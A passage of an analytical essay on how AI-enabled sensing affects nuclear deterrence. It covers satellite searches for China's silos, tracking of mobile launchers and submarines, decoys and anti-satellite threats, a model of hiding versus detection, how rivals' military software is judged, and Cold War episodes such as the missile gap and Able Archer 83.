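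Machine learning has also spread to other kinds of signal. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that the organisation preparing to monitor the nuclear test ban uses it to tell explosions from earthquakes, and that intelligence agencies use it to search trade and shipping records for illicit purchases. Attempts to detect nuclear plants automatically by their heat have shown some promise, but the plants' owners deliberately disguise the heat. Governments publish little about how often their systems are wrong, so outsiders have to rely on calculation.

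### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 20 real missile sites lie somewhere in a million satellite scenes. The software detects 99% of real sites and wrongly flags only 0.1% of empty scenes, which would be excellent performance. It will find about 20 real sites (19.8 on average) and raise about 1,000 false alarms:

*true finds = 20 × 0.99 ≈ 20*

*false alarms = 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000*

Only about one in 50 of the sites the software flags is real. Empty scenes outnumber real sites by 50,000 to one, so even accurate software produces many false alarms. The problem was worse in the Chinese search, where only 15 of about 2,100 candidates, or one in 140, were real sites.

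For fixed sites, false alarms are a manageable nuisance. The novices in the Chinese search spent a little over a second on each candidate, so one person could clear 1,000 false alarms in about 20 minutes. A follow-up sensor also removes most of them. If a radar pass keeps 95% of the real sites and rejects 95% of the false alarms, the analyst is left with 19 real sites and 50 false alarms, which a closer look can tell apart.

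Checking a detection with a second sensor helps only if the two sensors make different mistakes. A good inflatable decoy with metal foil inside might fool both the camera and the radar, and the second look would then make analysts more confident in a false detection. Analysts also need time for these checks. An analyst counting China's silos can spend a week on the remaining detections, but one following a vehicle gets a new batch of false alarms with every pass.

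### How people found China's silos

One of the most important open-source discoveries about nuclear forces in recent years began with a short Chinese state media video of a military exercise. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists matched features in the video to commercial satellite images and located a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres that outside researchers had not known about. New silos were under construction there beneath inflatable domes of the kind that cover tennis courts in winter.

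Within a month in 2021, Korda and other researchers had used the domes to identify three more fields in northern China, with room for 320 silos. That is more than twice as many silos as Russia operates and about 130 fewer than the United States has. U.S. Strategic Command quickly confirmed the finds.

The domes protected the silo construction from the desert weather and kept satellites from seeing into the holes. But nothing else in the desert looked like a row of identical white domes, so they also made the silos easier to find.

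According to Korda, people made the discovery by noticing something odd and then looking for more of it. A network like Missouri's could have scanned northern China for domes in hours, but only after someone had supplied examples and thought to run the search. Machine search therefore works best for finding more of what analysts already recognise, and there are often no examples of a rival's newest weapons. Analysts also can't tell from a count of silos how many hold missiles, because a closed silo looks the same from above whether it is loaded or empty.

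### Launchers on the move

A mobile missile launcher's last known position goes out of date within minutes, whereas a silo stays where a satellite photographed it. If the launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 20 square kilometres five minutes after the last sighting, and about 2,800 square kilometres after an hour. The area grows with the square of the time, so looking twice as often cuts the area to be searched by three quarters.

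Roads and terrain reduce the area to search within both circles. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) gives China's average density of standard roads at the time as 0.17 kilometres per square kilometre, so the one-hour circle would contain about 480 kilometres of road and the five-minute circle a little over three. An analyst with a good map could also rule out roads too steep or narrow for a vehicle weighing over 50 tonnes.

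Tracking a launcher depends heavily on how soon the next sensor arrives. Cameras are useless at night and under heavy cloud, which leaves radar. In a research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program*, an unnamed physicist argues that writers on this subject have played down regular gaps in coverage of tens of minutes, in which a launcher could repeatedly move tens of kilometres unnoticed.

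Radar detects moving vehicles by the slight change in an echo's frequency when they approach or recede. It therefore misses vehicles travelling across the beam and those moving too slowly, which meant below about 2.4 kilometres an hour by Li's figures for a system the United States was then planning. When a launcher stops, the operators have to switch to ordinary radar imaging and look for it among everything else parked in the area.

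The planned system had 21 radar satellites, each able to watch a given spot for about 13 minutes before the next took over. A satellite spends most of that time fairly low in the sky, so Li, a Chinese arms control scholar, calculated how often roadside objects would block its beam. On a street with three-storey buildings, the radar had about one chance in four of detecting a launcher that kept close to them. The odds were similar beside steep hillsides and almost zero beside rows of trees with wide crowns. Crews who knew the satellites' orbits could also choose their route and the weather they travelled in. Li therefore doubted that the system could follow launchers persistently.

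In a more elaborate study, the MIT doctoral thesis *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald (2021) similarly concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles. MacDonald simulated constellations of these satellites and attacks on the launchers they were tracking. The thesis found that a system good enough to support such an attack needed 50 or more satellites and would cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that several counter-measures that were cheap or already available could defeat it.

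The cost estimate may be out of date. Launches have become cheaper, and fifty satellites no longer seems like many now that companies operate constellations of hundreds or thousands. The argument about counter-measures is stronger, because a hillside blocks a satellite's beam regardless of what the satellite cost.

China is trying a different approach, with a radar satellite high enough to stay over the same region and so avoid gaps between passes. Chen reports in *3 satellites to track all?* that it has observed a Japanese-flagged oil tanker in the South China Sea from 35,800 kilometres up, and that three such satellites might cover the globe. But the tanker was about 340 metres long and 60 wide, roughly 450 times the area of a Chinese DF-31 launcher, which Li estimates at 18 metres by 2.5. It was also surrounded by open water rather than trees and other lorries. The demonstration is therefore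 good evidence that the satellite could track aircraft carriers, but weak evidence that it could track launchers.

#### Whether AI changes the balance

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better sensors, faster processing and more accurate missiles are making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. As a result, they argue, a second-strike capability is never permanent.

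Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson replied for the optimists that an image-recognition system has to tell a missile launcher from a commercial lorry, but would have very few pictures of launchers to learn from. The likely number of false alarms supports their argument. If an area contains 20 launchers and 100,000 lorries, a program that mistakes only one lorry in a thousand for a launcher will report 100 false launchers each time it scans the area.

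Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, accepts most of this but thinks it misses how militaries work. They collect their own secret images for training, their analysts can narrow the search using what they know of the rival's doctrine and habits, and they can send a drone to check a lorry they are unsure about. Kallenborn adds that the system would not have to work every day, because an attacker might only need to know where everything was for a brief period.

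An attacker trying to destroy all of a state's launchers would have to be very good at finding each one. If it has a 99% chance of locating each of 20 launchers, and the chances are independent, it will locate all 20 only 82% of the time. Nearly one attempt in five would leave at least one launcher free to retaliate, even if every weapon the attacker fired hit its target. At 95% per launcher, the chance of finding them all falls to 36%. Impressive improvements in AI may therefore do little for an attacker that needs certainty, at least against a state with more than a handful of launchers. A very small arsenal is much more exposed, since an attacker with a 95% chance of locating each of four launchers would find them all about four times in five.

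### Submarines

Submarines are easy to observe until they dive. Outsiders noticed when Khabarovsk left its shipyard, and 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020) reported that commercial radar images taken that year showed an experimental North Korean missile submarine under a dockside awning. Once a submarine is underwater, searchers depend mostly on sound, because seawater absorbs light and radar within a short distance.

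The search area is also larger than on land, because a submarine isn't confined to roads. One that leaves a coastal port at only ten knots could be anywhere in about 300,000 square kilometres of ocean a day later.

Kallenborn argues that AI will help forces hunting submarines. Cheap autonomous vessels could wait outside ports and in narrow straits and scatter sensors across wider areas, and software could combine the readings. Detecting a submarine as it leaves port matters most, because it greatly reduces the area to search. People have already seen unidentified drones over the American base at Bangor, where eight missile submarines are based, though nobody has said publicly who was flying them.

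These are reasons to expect progress, but Kallenborn gives no measured detection range or rate. Navies keep their sensors and their submarines' noise levels secret, so outsiders cannot easily check claims from either side. Autonomous decoys may also counter autonomous hunters. In 2019, Russia was reportedly developing an underwater drone that imitates the sound of a missile submarine. An analyst could say with some confidence that submarines near their ports have become easier to find, but the public evidence doesn't support a firm view about those already in deep water.

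### Covers, decoys and attacks on satellites

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats mobile missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve together. Examples from North Korea and China support this view. North Korea built an awning partly to hide a submarine from cameras, but radar passed through it. China put domes over its missile silos, which kept cameras from seeing inside but revealed where the silos were. The obvious next steps in concealment are a roof that blocks radar and domes with no silos under them.

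States use decoys to make their weapons harder to find. If a state has 20 launchers and adds 80 convincing decoys, an attacker who cannot tell them apart has to target all 100 vehicles. Unconvincing decoys hurt the state that uses them, because the other side can use them to train its software to recognize dummies, for example by their lack of refueling or guards. To keep working, decoys have to copy the routine around a weapon as well as its shape, so they cost more than the price of an inflatable suggests.

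A rival can also deceive machine search by corrupting the data the software learns from. Kallenborn mentions altering the labels on a rival's training images and releasing manipulated pictures. Either could make a program overlook real launchers, and its operators might not find out until they needed it. A careful agency would guard its training data and keep checking its software against sites it knows. Outside researchers who rely on open sources are more vulnerable, because they have few ways to check a picture apart from buying another one from a different company. Korda lists manipulated satellite images and AI-generated fakes among their field's growing problems.

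A state can also attack the satellites. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) surveys recent articles in *Military Thought*, a journal affiliated with Russia's defence ministry. Several of the journal's writers worry that small commercial radar satellites defeat *maskirovka*, the Russian practice of camouflage and deception. They discuss blinding cameras with lasers, sending jamming satellites into the same orbits and destroying ground stations. They also regard commercial constellations as legitimate targets because Ukraine has used them. The ban on interfering with monitoring satellites lapsed with New START.

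Large satellite constellations are hard to defeat one satellite at a time. Burdette (2025), in *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space*, argues that whether a network keeps working as it loses satellites matters more than whether any single satellite survives, which has been the focus of alarm about space warfare. By that standard, American networks of hundreds or thousands of small satellites are becoming more resilient to Chinese attack. Burdette adds that the same physics will make it hard for the United States to shut down China's satellites. If that is right, both governments will probably be able to keep watching each other through much of a conventional war.

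A nuclear explosion in orbit is the exception. An American nuclear test in space in 1962 damaged at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or launched in the following weeks, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026). The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Suspicion that Russia is developing one to put there centres on the satellite Kosmos 2553. Stein, who gives its number as 2558, thinks it may have been there to test electronics in a high-radiation orbit and that it has apparently failed.

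Such a weapon would damage Russian satellites too, so Russia would have reason to keep it for an extreme case. Its use could also be dangerously easy to misread. The United States is moving its missile-warning satellites from a few high orbits to many lower ones, which makes them harder to destroy one by one but brings some of them closer to where an explosion would do the most damage. An explosion that Russia intended only to stop reconnaissance could therefore also disable part of the US early-warning system.

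### A model of the race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog have tried to model this kind of competition mathematically. The hider in their model is a government secretly building its first nuclear weapon, and the model does not cover AI in the arsenals of the United States, Russia or China. It is still useful here because it shows the assumptions needed to conclude that concealment will win.

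The model gives hiding technology and detection technology a score each and subtracts one from the other:

*gap = hiding score − detection score*

The hiding score starts at 20 and the detection score at 50, reflecting a judgment that detectors are well ahead today. The hiding score, which includes AI that can do the work of scarce experts, rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The detection score rises in jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade after a shock such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In the standard case, detection gains five points in year three and four in year seven.

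The gap then determines the chance of detecting a secret programme:

*chance of detection = 10% + 90% ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))*

This curve is steep. The chance of detection is 98% when the detectors lead by ten points, 55% when the scores are level, and 12% when the hiders lead by ten. It never falls below 10%, because a defector or a lucky photograph can always expose a programme. The model also assumes a 5% chance each year that some state makes a secret attempt. Allison and Herzog get that figure by assigning half a percent to each of about ten technically capable states, and it roughly matches the rate at which such programmes have come to light since 1991.

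They run three speeds of progress. In "Limited AI" the hiding technologies double about every three years, in "Disruptive AI" every 25 months, and in "Transformative AI" every seven months. They also test a "moonshot", meaning three larger detection upgrades in years one, three and six, and an "opportunism" setting in which up to four times as many attempts occur once the hiders have a large lead. The results are the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years:

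| Speed of progress | Standard detection | With moonshot | With opportunism | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Almost everything in the first two columns depends on when hiding overtakes detection. Detection is nearly certain until then, but afterwards the risk of an undetected attempt builds up at about 4.5% a year (a 5% chance of an attempt times a 90% chance of missing it). With standard detection, hiding overtakes it after about 6.3 years in the slowest scenario, 4.4 in the middle one and just over one in the fastest. The moonshot achieves so little in the fastest scenario because it delays that date by only about four months.

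The most encouraging result is also fragile. In the slowest scenario, the moonshot cuts the risk to almost nothing over the ten years the calculation covers. But by the model's equation, the hiding score passes the detectors' final score after about 10.3 years, so a government that funded the moonshot and then relaxed its efforts would be safe for little more than a decade. The scenario also assumes that AI levels off at around the ability of a capable graduate student, which no longer looks realistic.

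Allison and Herzog present the model as a way of organising the problem, not as a forecast. This is sensible because nobody can measure a "hiding score". They argue more broadly that commercial companies continuously improve the hiders' tools, while improvements in detection depend on slower-moving governments, budgets and crises. This argument fits secret bomb programmes better than mobile missiles. Commercial companies also build the radar satellites that worry Russian officers, so they help the searchers too.

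### When watching becomes a threat

An observer who knows where a rival's missiles are can tell how large the force is and whether it is moving, and can also use the same information to target the missiles.

In Li's study, American commanders know where a Chinese launcher is when they fire from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away. The launcher can drive for the 14 minutes the warheads take to arrive, so the attacker spaces them along every road it could have reached. This takes two warheads per launcher at 20 kilometres an hour, eight at 40 kilometres an hour and about 40 at 90 kilometres an hour. Li assumed 20 launchers, so several hundred warheads would be enough to destroy them all at normal speeds, and the United States had more than that. Driving faster would force the attacker to use more warheads, but it would also make the launcher easier for a moving-target radar to detect.

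Mobility alone did not protect the Chinese missiles, which were safe only if the United States did not know their locations at the outset. China's force has grown greatly since 2007, which makes an attacker's calculations much harder, but each launcher is still safe only if its location is unknown. A Chinese officer would see a tracking network as part of an attack on China's second-strike capability, even if its owner had built it to monitor a treaty.

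An observer could check a limit on the number of mobile launchers using week-old pictures, but would need a position only minutes old to hit one. In principle, rivals could therefore tolerate occasional counting while objecting to continuous tracking. This distinction does not work for silos, because a picture good enough to count them also shows their permanent locations. It is also weakening for mobile launchers, because satellites that pass every few minutes can be used for both counting and tracking.

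The watched state can't test the observer's network, so it will respond to what it fears the network can do. It may move its launchers more often, add decoys or build more missiles, each of which makes the observer's next count less reliable. In a crisis, such moves also become ambiguous. Kallenborn imagines a Russian official who learns that American bombers have dispersed and has to decide whether the United States fears a strike or is preparing one.

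Planners may still hold these fears even though studies such as MacDonald's suggest that launchers can still hide cheaply. In the 1980s the United States proposed a space-based missile defence system that never entered service. Soviet planners, Stein writes, assumed that the system would work and expanded their own weapons programmes to overcome it.

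## Estimating what a rival's software can do and what it is for

A government will almost never be able to run a rival's targeting software. Its analysts have to judge how well the software works and what the rival means to do with it from indirect evidence, such as the contracts that funded it, the chips it runs on and the exercises in which troops use it. American analysts faced a similar question about capability in the late 1950s and greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles. Historians still disagree about how far Soviet officials misread American intentions in 1983.

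### Indirect evidence about military software

China's armed forces openly advertise some of the software they want to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger collection. They also used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large share themselves, referring back to the Chinese.

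The PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, software to spot camouflaged people, and algorithms to work out satellites' orbits. Many requests concerned finding submarines by their sound. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is experimenting with AI-enabled targeting on land, at sea, in the air and in space, with an emphasis on countering American strengths at sea and in orbit.

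But a request shows only that some office in the PLA wanted something. Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, which suggests they were prototypes, and none was for a major weapon. The collection contains no classified requests, and most requests for nuclear software are probably classified. The researchers did not count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks. The requests have since gone offline, so the findings will be hard for others to check.

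Award notices are stronger evidence, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* collected 2,857 of them from the same two years. They name 1,560 winning organisations, of which only 338 won more than once. State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still lead. An earlier CSET study analysed 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 purchasing records from 2020. The two studies used different kinds of record, so the jump from 343 to 2,857 is only rough evidence of growth. Even an award doesn't show that the supplier delivered working software or that a unit uses it.

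Published research shows what a country's scientists can do under good conditions, which is often better than what its forces have. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that the best object-detection models that fit on small onboard processors perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. An analyst who relied on journals would tend to overrate the weapons in service and would miss any secret work.

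Official statements mostly describe ambitions. Pete Hegseth, the U.S. defence secretary, has called for an "AI-first" force, but Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, finds that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data. A Chinese analyst who took Hegseth's phrase as a description of the current force would badly overestimate what its software can do.

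Displays and exercises at least involve real equipment. China's military parade in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade is good evidence that these vehicles exist, but very little evidence that they can operate alone. In an exercise, an observer can sometimes tell that a person is in control. Many drones in Ukraine, for instance, trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. If a drone has no cable and listeners pick up no control signal, it is probably flying itself, though it may only be following a preloaded route.

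Satellites can also photograph data centres, and a building's power supply gives a rough idea of how much computing it can do, which sets an upper limit on the models its owner could train there. But the same building could be training a chatbot, a weather model or a program that hunts submarines, and finding out which would take inspection or an agreement to monitor computing power. Chip purchases show demand for computing, but not what it is for. Probasco and colleagues found, for example, that the PLA is seeking advanced American-designed chips.

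Wreckage is more informative. Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson processors in both Russian and Ukrainian drones, and Russia gets them through grey-market suppliers. The processor limits how large a program the drone can run at a useful speed. If the drone's memory survives and is not encrypted, engineers may also recover the program itself. This works for weapons that armies lose by the thousand, but not for early-warning computers, which Russia will not lose on a battlefield in Ukraine.

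Analysts can get direct access to that kind of software only through espionage. With a stolen copy, they could run it, test it on decoys and measure its mistakes. They would not learn from the copy how far its operators trust it or what orders they have for overriding it. A human source might know both, but might also exaggerate or repeat rumours, and analysts can seldom check the source's account against the program.

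### Why performance stays uncertain

If the owner of a stolen program retrains it two months later, analysts' measurements of the stolen copy no longer describe the software in use, yet the weapon looks the same. Even a small change can matter a great deal. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells AI guidance modules for drones at about $300 each. According to a think-tank study that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. An observer who counted the drones correctly but didn't know how they navigated could be wrong by a factor of five about how many would arrive.

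Test results are a poor guide to how software will perform in war because an enemy adapts. Steckler recalls that U.S. Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by covering themselves with cardboard boxes or posing as trees. Troops on both sides in Ukraine use plywood decoys, smoke and cloaks that hide body heat, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data. Real conditions also vary more than any set of training examples. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where it operates, yet its cars still need help from remote staff in difficult situations. No military has comparable data from the places where it expects to fight or from a nuclear war.

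Success at one task may also have little effect on the outcome. Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, could at first process fewer than 100 targets a day. According to an official Steckler cites, image recognition raised that to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck about 13,000 targets, or some 340 a day, so the software's speed probably did not limit the campaign. A rival that took 5,000 a day as a measure of striking power would have overestimated it by a factor of more than ten. Steckler adds that the faster strikes have not brought strategic success.

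The owner can misjudge the software too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a common cycle. When a technology is new and heavily promoted, people trust it more than it deserves and become prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer over better evidence. Accidents and disappointments may then leave them trusting it too little even as it improves, which Horowitz calls a trust gap. With enough experience, their expectations should come to match its performance.

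Laboratory evidence for automation bias is fairly good. Horowitz cites experiments in which people who monitored instruments with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who had no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The standard example of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War. Leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well, and their army probably fought worse as a result.

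An analyst therefore has to estimate both how well a system works and how well its owner thinks it works. In a crisis, the owner's belief matters more. A government might attack if it wrongly believed its software had found every enemy launcher. It would lose the protection of a good filter for false alarms if it wrongly distrusted it. Horowitz presents the cycle as a sketch and says there is only early evidence of how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems. No outsider can say what stage the Russian or Chinese nuclear forces have reached.

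Steckler's study helps explain why adoption lags behind invention. It groups the obstacles in the U.S. military into technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. The Army took twelve years to replace its physical fitness test. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI programme described the Army's data as scattered, unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape".

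Steckler expects a major war with a country like China to remove most of these obstacles. An estimate that was accurate in peacetime could then quickly become too low. The study's main example is conventional drones, and the obstacles in China may be quite different. A three-month PLA software project avoids some of the Pentagon's delays, but the PLA would still have to get a successful prototype into thousands of units.

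### One program, several purposes

Even if analysts knew exactly how well a program could find mobile missile launchers in satellite images, they would not know why the rival had built it. The same code might serve any of three purposes. It could warn of a coming attack by detecting many launchers leaving their bases at once. After absorbing an attack, the rival could use it to retaliate against the missiles its enemy had held back. The rival could also use it to destroy the launchers before they fired.

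China's interest in submarine detection is also ambiguous. American attack submarines would threaten a Chinese fleet crossing to Taiwan, so the PLA has a strong conventional reason to look for them. But better detection might also expose the submarines that carry American nuclear missiles. The wording of the requests can mislead too, since several of those about space use the Chinese word for "target", which can mean something to attack or an object to detect. Some maritime requests could serve research or safety at sea, but Probasco and colleagues assume a military or security use because the PLA issued them. This assumption is reasonable, but it is based on who issued the requests and would be the same for almost any purpose the software had.

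Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how little such evidence is worth. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is seeking the ability to disarm the analyst's country in a first strike. The rival then introduces software that finds launchers. The analyst thinks a rival seeking a first strike would be 90% likely to do this, but that any other rival would be 70% likely to do it too, for warning or retaliation:

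*chance of a first-strike aim = (0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.18 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 24%*

The software looks alarming, yet it has moved the estimate by only four percentage points. An analyst would learn more from something that few states would do unless they were planning to strike first. One candidate is a repeated exercise in which the rival's forces practise hitting every silo, launcher and submarine within minutes, without a simulated attack on themselves beforehand. If that is 60% likely for a rival seeking a first strike and 10% likely for any other, the estimate triples:

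*chance of a first-strike aim = (0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 60%*

If analysts watched closely enough to be sure the exercise had never taken place, the estimate would fall from 20% to 10%.

Weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent. Five independent signs, each as weak as the launcher-finding software, would raise the estimate from 20% to 47%. But an alarmed analyst can easily treat a new data centre, a purchase of chips, a batch of contracts, a research programme and the software itself as separate evidence when all five may follow from one decision to modernise. If they do, they count as little more than one sign, and the estimate should stay near 24%.

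The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. An analyst who began at 50% would reach 56% after seeing the software, and a colleague who began at 20% would reach 24%, so they would still disagree about as much as before. A rival that knows what evidence analysts look for can also stage or hide it, unless doing so would take a lot of money or effort.

### Worst-case planning and caution

Planners who cannot tell what a rival intends often assume the worst and build extra weapons. This wastes money if they are wrong, but underestimating the threat could leave them unable to retaliate. The rival, however, sees the extra weapons and may reason the same way.

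Horowitz notes that uncertainty could make governments careful, although most arguments about AI and nuclear danger assume it will lead them into bad choices. Militaries want their systems to work, and leaders generally avoid giving up control over escalation. A leader who doubts that an attack would destroy all of a rival's launchers also has a good reason not to attack.

These arguments apply to different decisions. A government can assume the worst when it decides how many weapons to build and still be cautious about using them. Both tendencies appeared during the Cold War.

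#### The missile gap

In the summer of 1957 the Soviet Union made sudden advances in spaceflight and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many missiles it would deploy. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a top-secret memorandum of May 1961, records the previous year's forecasts. For mid-1961, the Army and Navy had expected 50 ICBMs on launchers, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. For mid-1963, they had expected 200, 400 and 700 respectively.

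In September 1961, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the agencies' estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, citing new information, but left the estimate of medium-range missiles largely unchanged. Even the lowest of the earlier ICBM forecasts had therefore been too high by a factor of at least two, and the Air Force's by a factor of at least eight.

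Assumptions caused much of the error. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately, though they did rather badly on medium-range missiles. Interests mattered too, since the Air Force, which had the highest forecast, also operated America's ICBMs. Day argues in *Of myths and missiles* that Air Force generals could keep making the worst-case argument until a satellite mission in late 1961 proved that there were not large numbers of ICBMs in unexplored parts of Siberia. Before then, the absence of missiles in photographs was weak evidence that the Soviets had few, because so much of the country had not been photographed.

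The CIA's own verdicts on the estimates are fairly gentle. Its *What was the Missile Gap?* calls them "reasonable, although erroneous", and its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that they contributed to the crisis without causing it. The *History* puts more weight on how strongly the Soviet advances impressed officials, legislators and the public. The CIA is judging its own mistakes and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the point about public alarm is plausible.

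When evidence is scarce, planners are strongly tempted to assume the worst, but they don't always do so. The strategist Wohlstetter (1974) argued that after overestimating Soviet missiles for about three years during the missile gap, the United States underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer. The same article described American spending on strategic forces as high and level from 1956 to 1961 and falling afterward. That timing fits the idea that fear of a gap encouraged spending, though spending was already high before the gap appeared.

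The temptation to emphasize the worst case also persisted after the Cold War. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that a 1999 U.S. intelligence estimate prominently featured the possibility that Iran could test an ICBM in the second half of the following decade. Iran did not test one in that period. The estimate also listed what was "most likely", but a hurried reader would have seen the worst case first.

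According to a CIA study (1975), spies, intercepted communications and photographs together closed the information gap about Soviet missiles in late 1961. An argument about what a rival's software can do could last much longer, because no search could rule out a hidden capability in the way that satellite photographs of Siberia could eventually rule out large hidden missile fields.

#### RYAN and Able Archer

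In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main task was not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack. The text of the speech, from Ukrainian archives, appears in a collection by the National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that gathers declassified documents. The resulting programme was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Horowitz and colleagues call it VRYAN and describe it as a working computer model.

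In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations abroad a list of 20 tasks. Officers were to find out where leaders would go in a war, how much blood was in blood banks and what church leaders were doing. Soviet and East German officials later considered other signs, such as full government car parks, officials leaving receptions all at once, museums removing their treasures and the mass slaughter of livestock. Most of these signs are weak because they also occur in peacetime. Watching missile depots, which was also on the list, was more likely to give a real warning.

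RYAN's long list of indicators, which eventually reached 292, made the problem worse. If each had a one in 20 chance of appearing on an ordinary day, about 15 would appear that day even without any plan to attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, recalled that stations had to report alarming information even when they doubted it.

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. That year it used new message formats and simulated a move through the stages of alert. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the U.S. Air Forces in Europe, noticed their activity but advised against raising the American alert level.

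The argument that this was a close call draws heavily on American documents. In 1989 Perroots wrote that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". An advisory board to the president then held more than 75 interviews and concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on "a hair trigger". It thought some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. The National Security Archive (2025) published several of these records after the State Department removed 15 pages about the exercise from its official history. Soviet evidence includes Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov's public statement, shortly after the exercise, that NATO exercises were becoming harder to distinguish from preparations for aggression.

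In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles draws on archives in former Soviet allies to reach the opposite conclusion. He shows that East German officers knew the outline of the exercise beforehand and reported that its nuclear phase reflected training goals. An East German spy inside NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. Soviet listeners monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. The alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use, when frightened commanders would have wanted it most. When the Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee, next met on 15 November, it discussed domestic business.

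In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, Miles (2021) also doubts that the aircraft alert meant what Perroots later feared. The evidence does not prove that crews had loaded nuclear weapons and were ready to fly. U.S. intelligence analysts argued in a 1984 estimate that Moscow would have alerted far more than a few air units if it had expected an attack.

Both camps cite the same Soviet general, Viktor Yesin. He said in one interview that nuclear forces had gone on "combat alert", and in another that commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise. The two statements are compatible, because an officer can take precautions against something unlikely.

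The evidence favours Miles's view that Soviet leaders did not come close to ordering an attack. Even the National Security Archive acknowledges that there is no evidence of an "imminent" launch. It is harder to say how frightened they were, because many KGB and military records are still closed. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was also too ill to attend meetings, so the Politburo's minutes may not reflect what worried him. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving ambassador in Washington, thought Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he served who believed that a surprise attack could come at any moment.

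In the autumn of 1983, the Soviet government assumed the worst when it told its spies what to look for, but its commanders took only limited precautions. Perroots was also uncertain and chose to wait. This supports the argument that uncertainty makes people cautious in a crisis, although two CIA officials later warned that another officer in his position might have recommended an alert, with serious consequences. The sample is also biased toward cases in which caution held, because a failure would have meant nuclear war.

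RYAN's weakness may have helped, because its calculations probably did not drive Soviet decisions during Able Archer in November 1983, whatever effect its alarming reports had on individual leaders. Miles found that it was still a research project that year, and officials did not settle its indicators until 1986. The month before Able Archer, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had not yet been taken. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, considered it a waste of time.

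A modern version of RYAN could be more persuasive. One PLA request is for software that gathers reports of events and predicts "the future direction of such events", and others are for software that would use news and social media to forecast political tension. Nothing in the requests links the software to nuclear warning. But if a government did use such a system to judge whether an attack was coming, the system could rely on indicators as weak as RYAN's without attracting the same distrust. The early period of overconfidence that Horowitz describes would then be the most dangerous time, because officers might believe a forecast that their predecessors would have ignored.

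### What confidence in retaliation reveals

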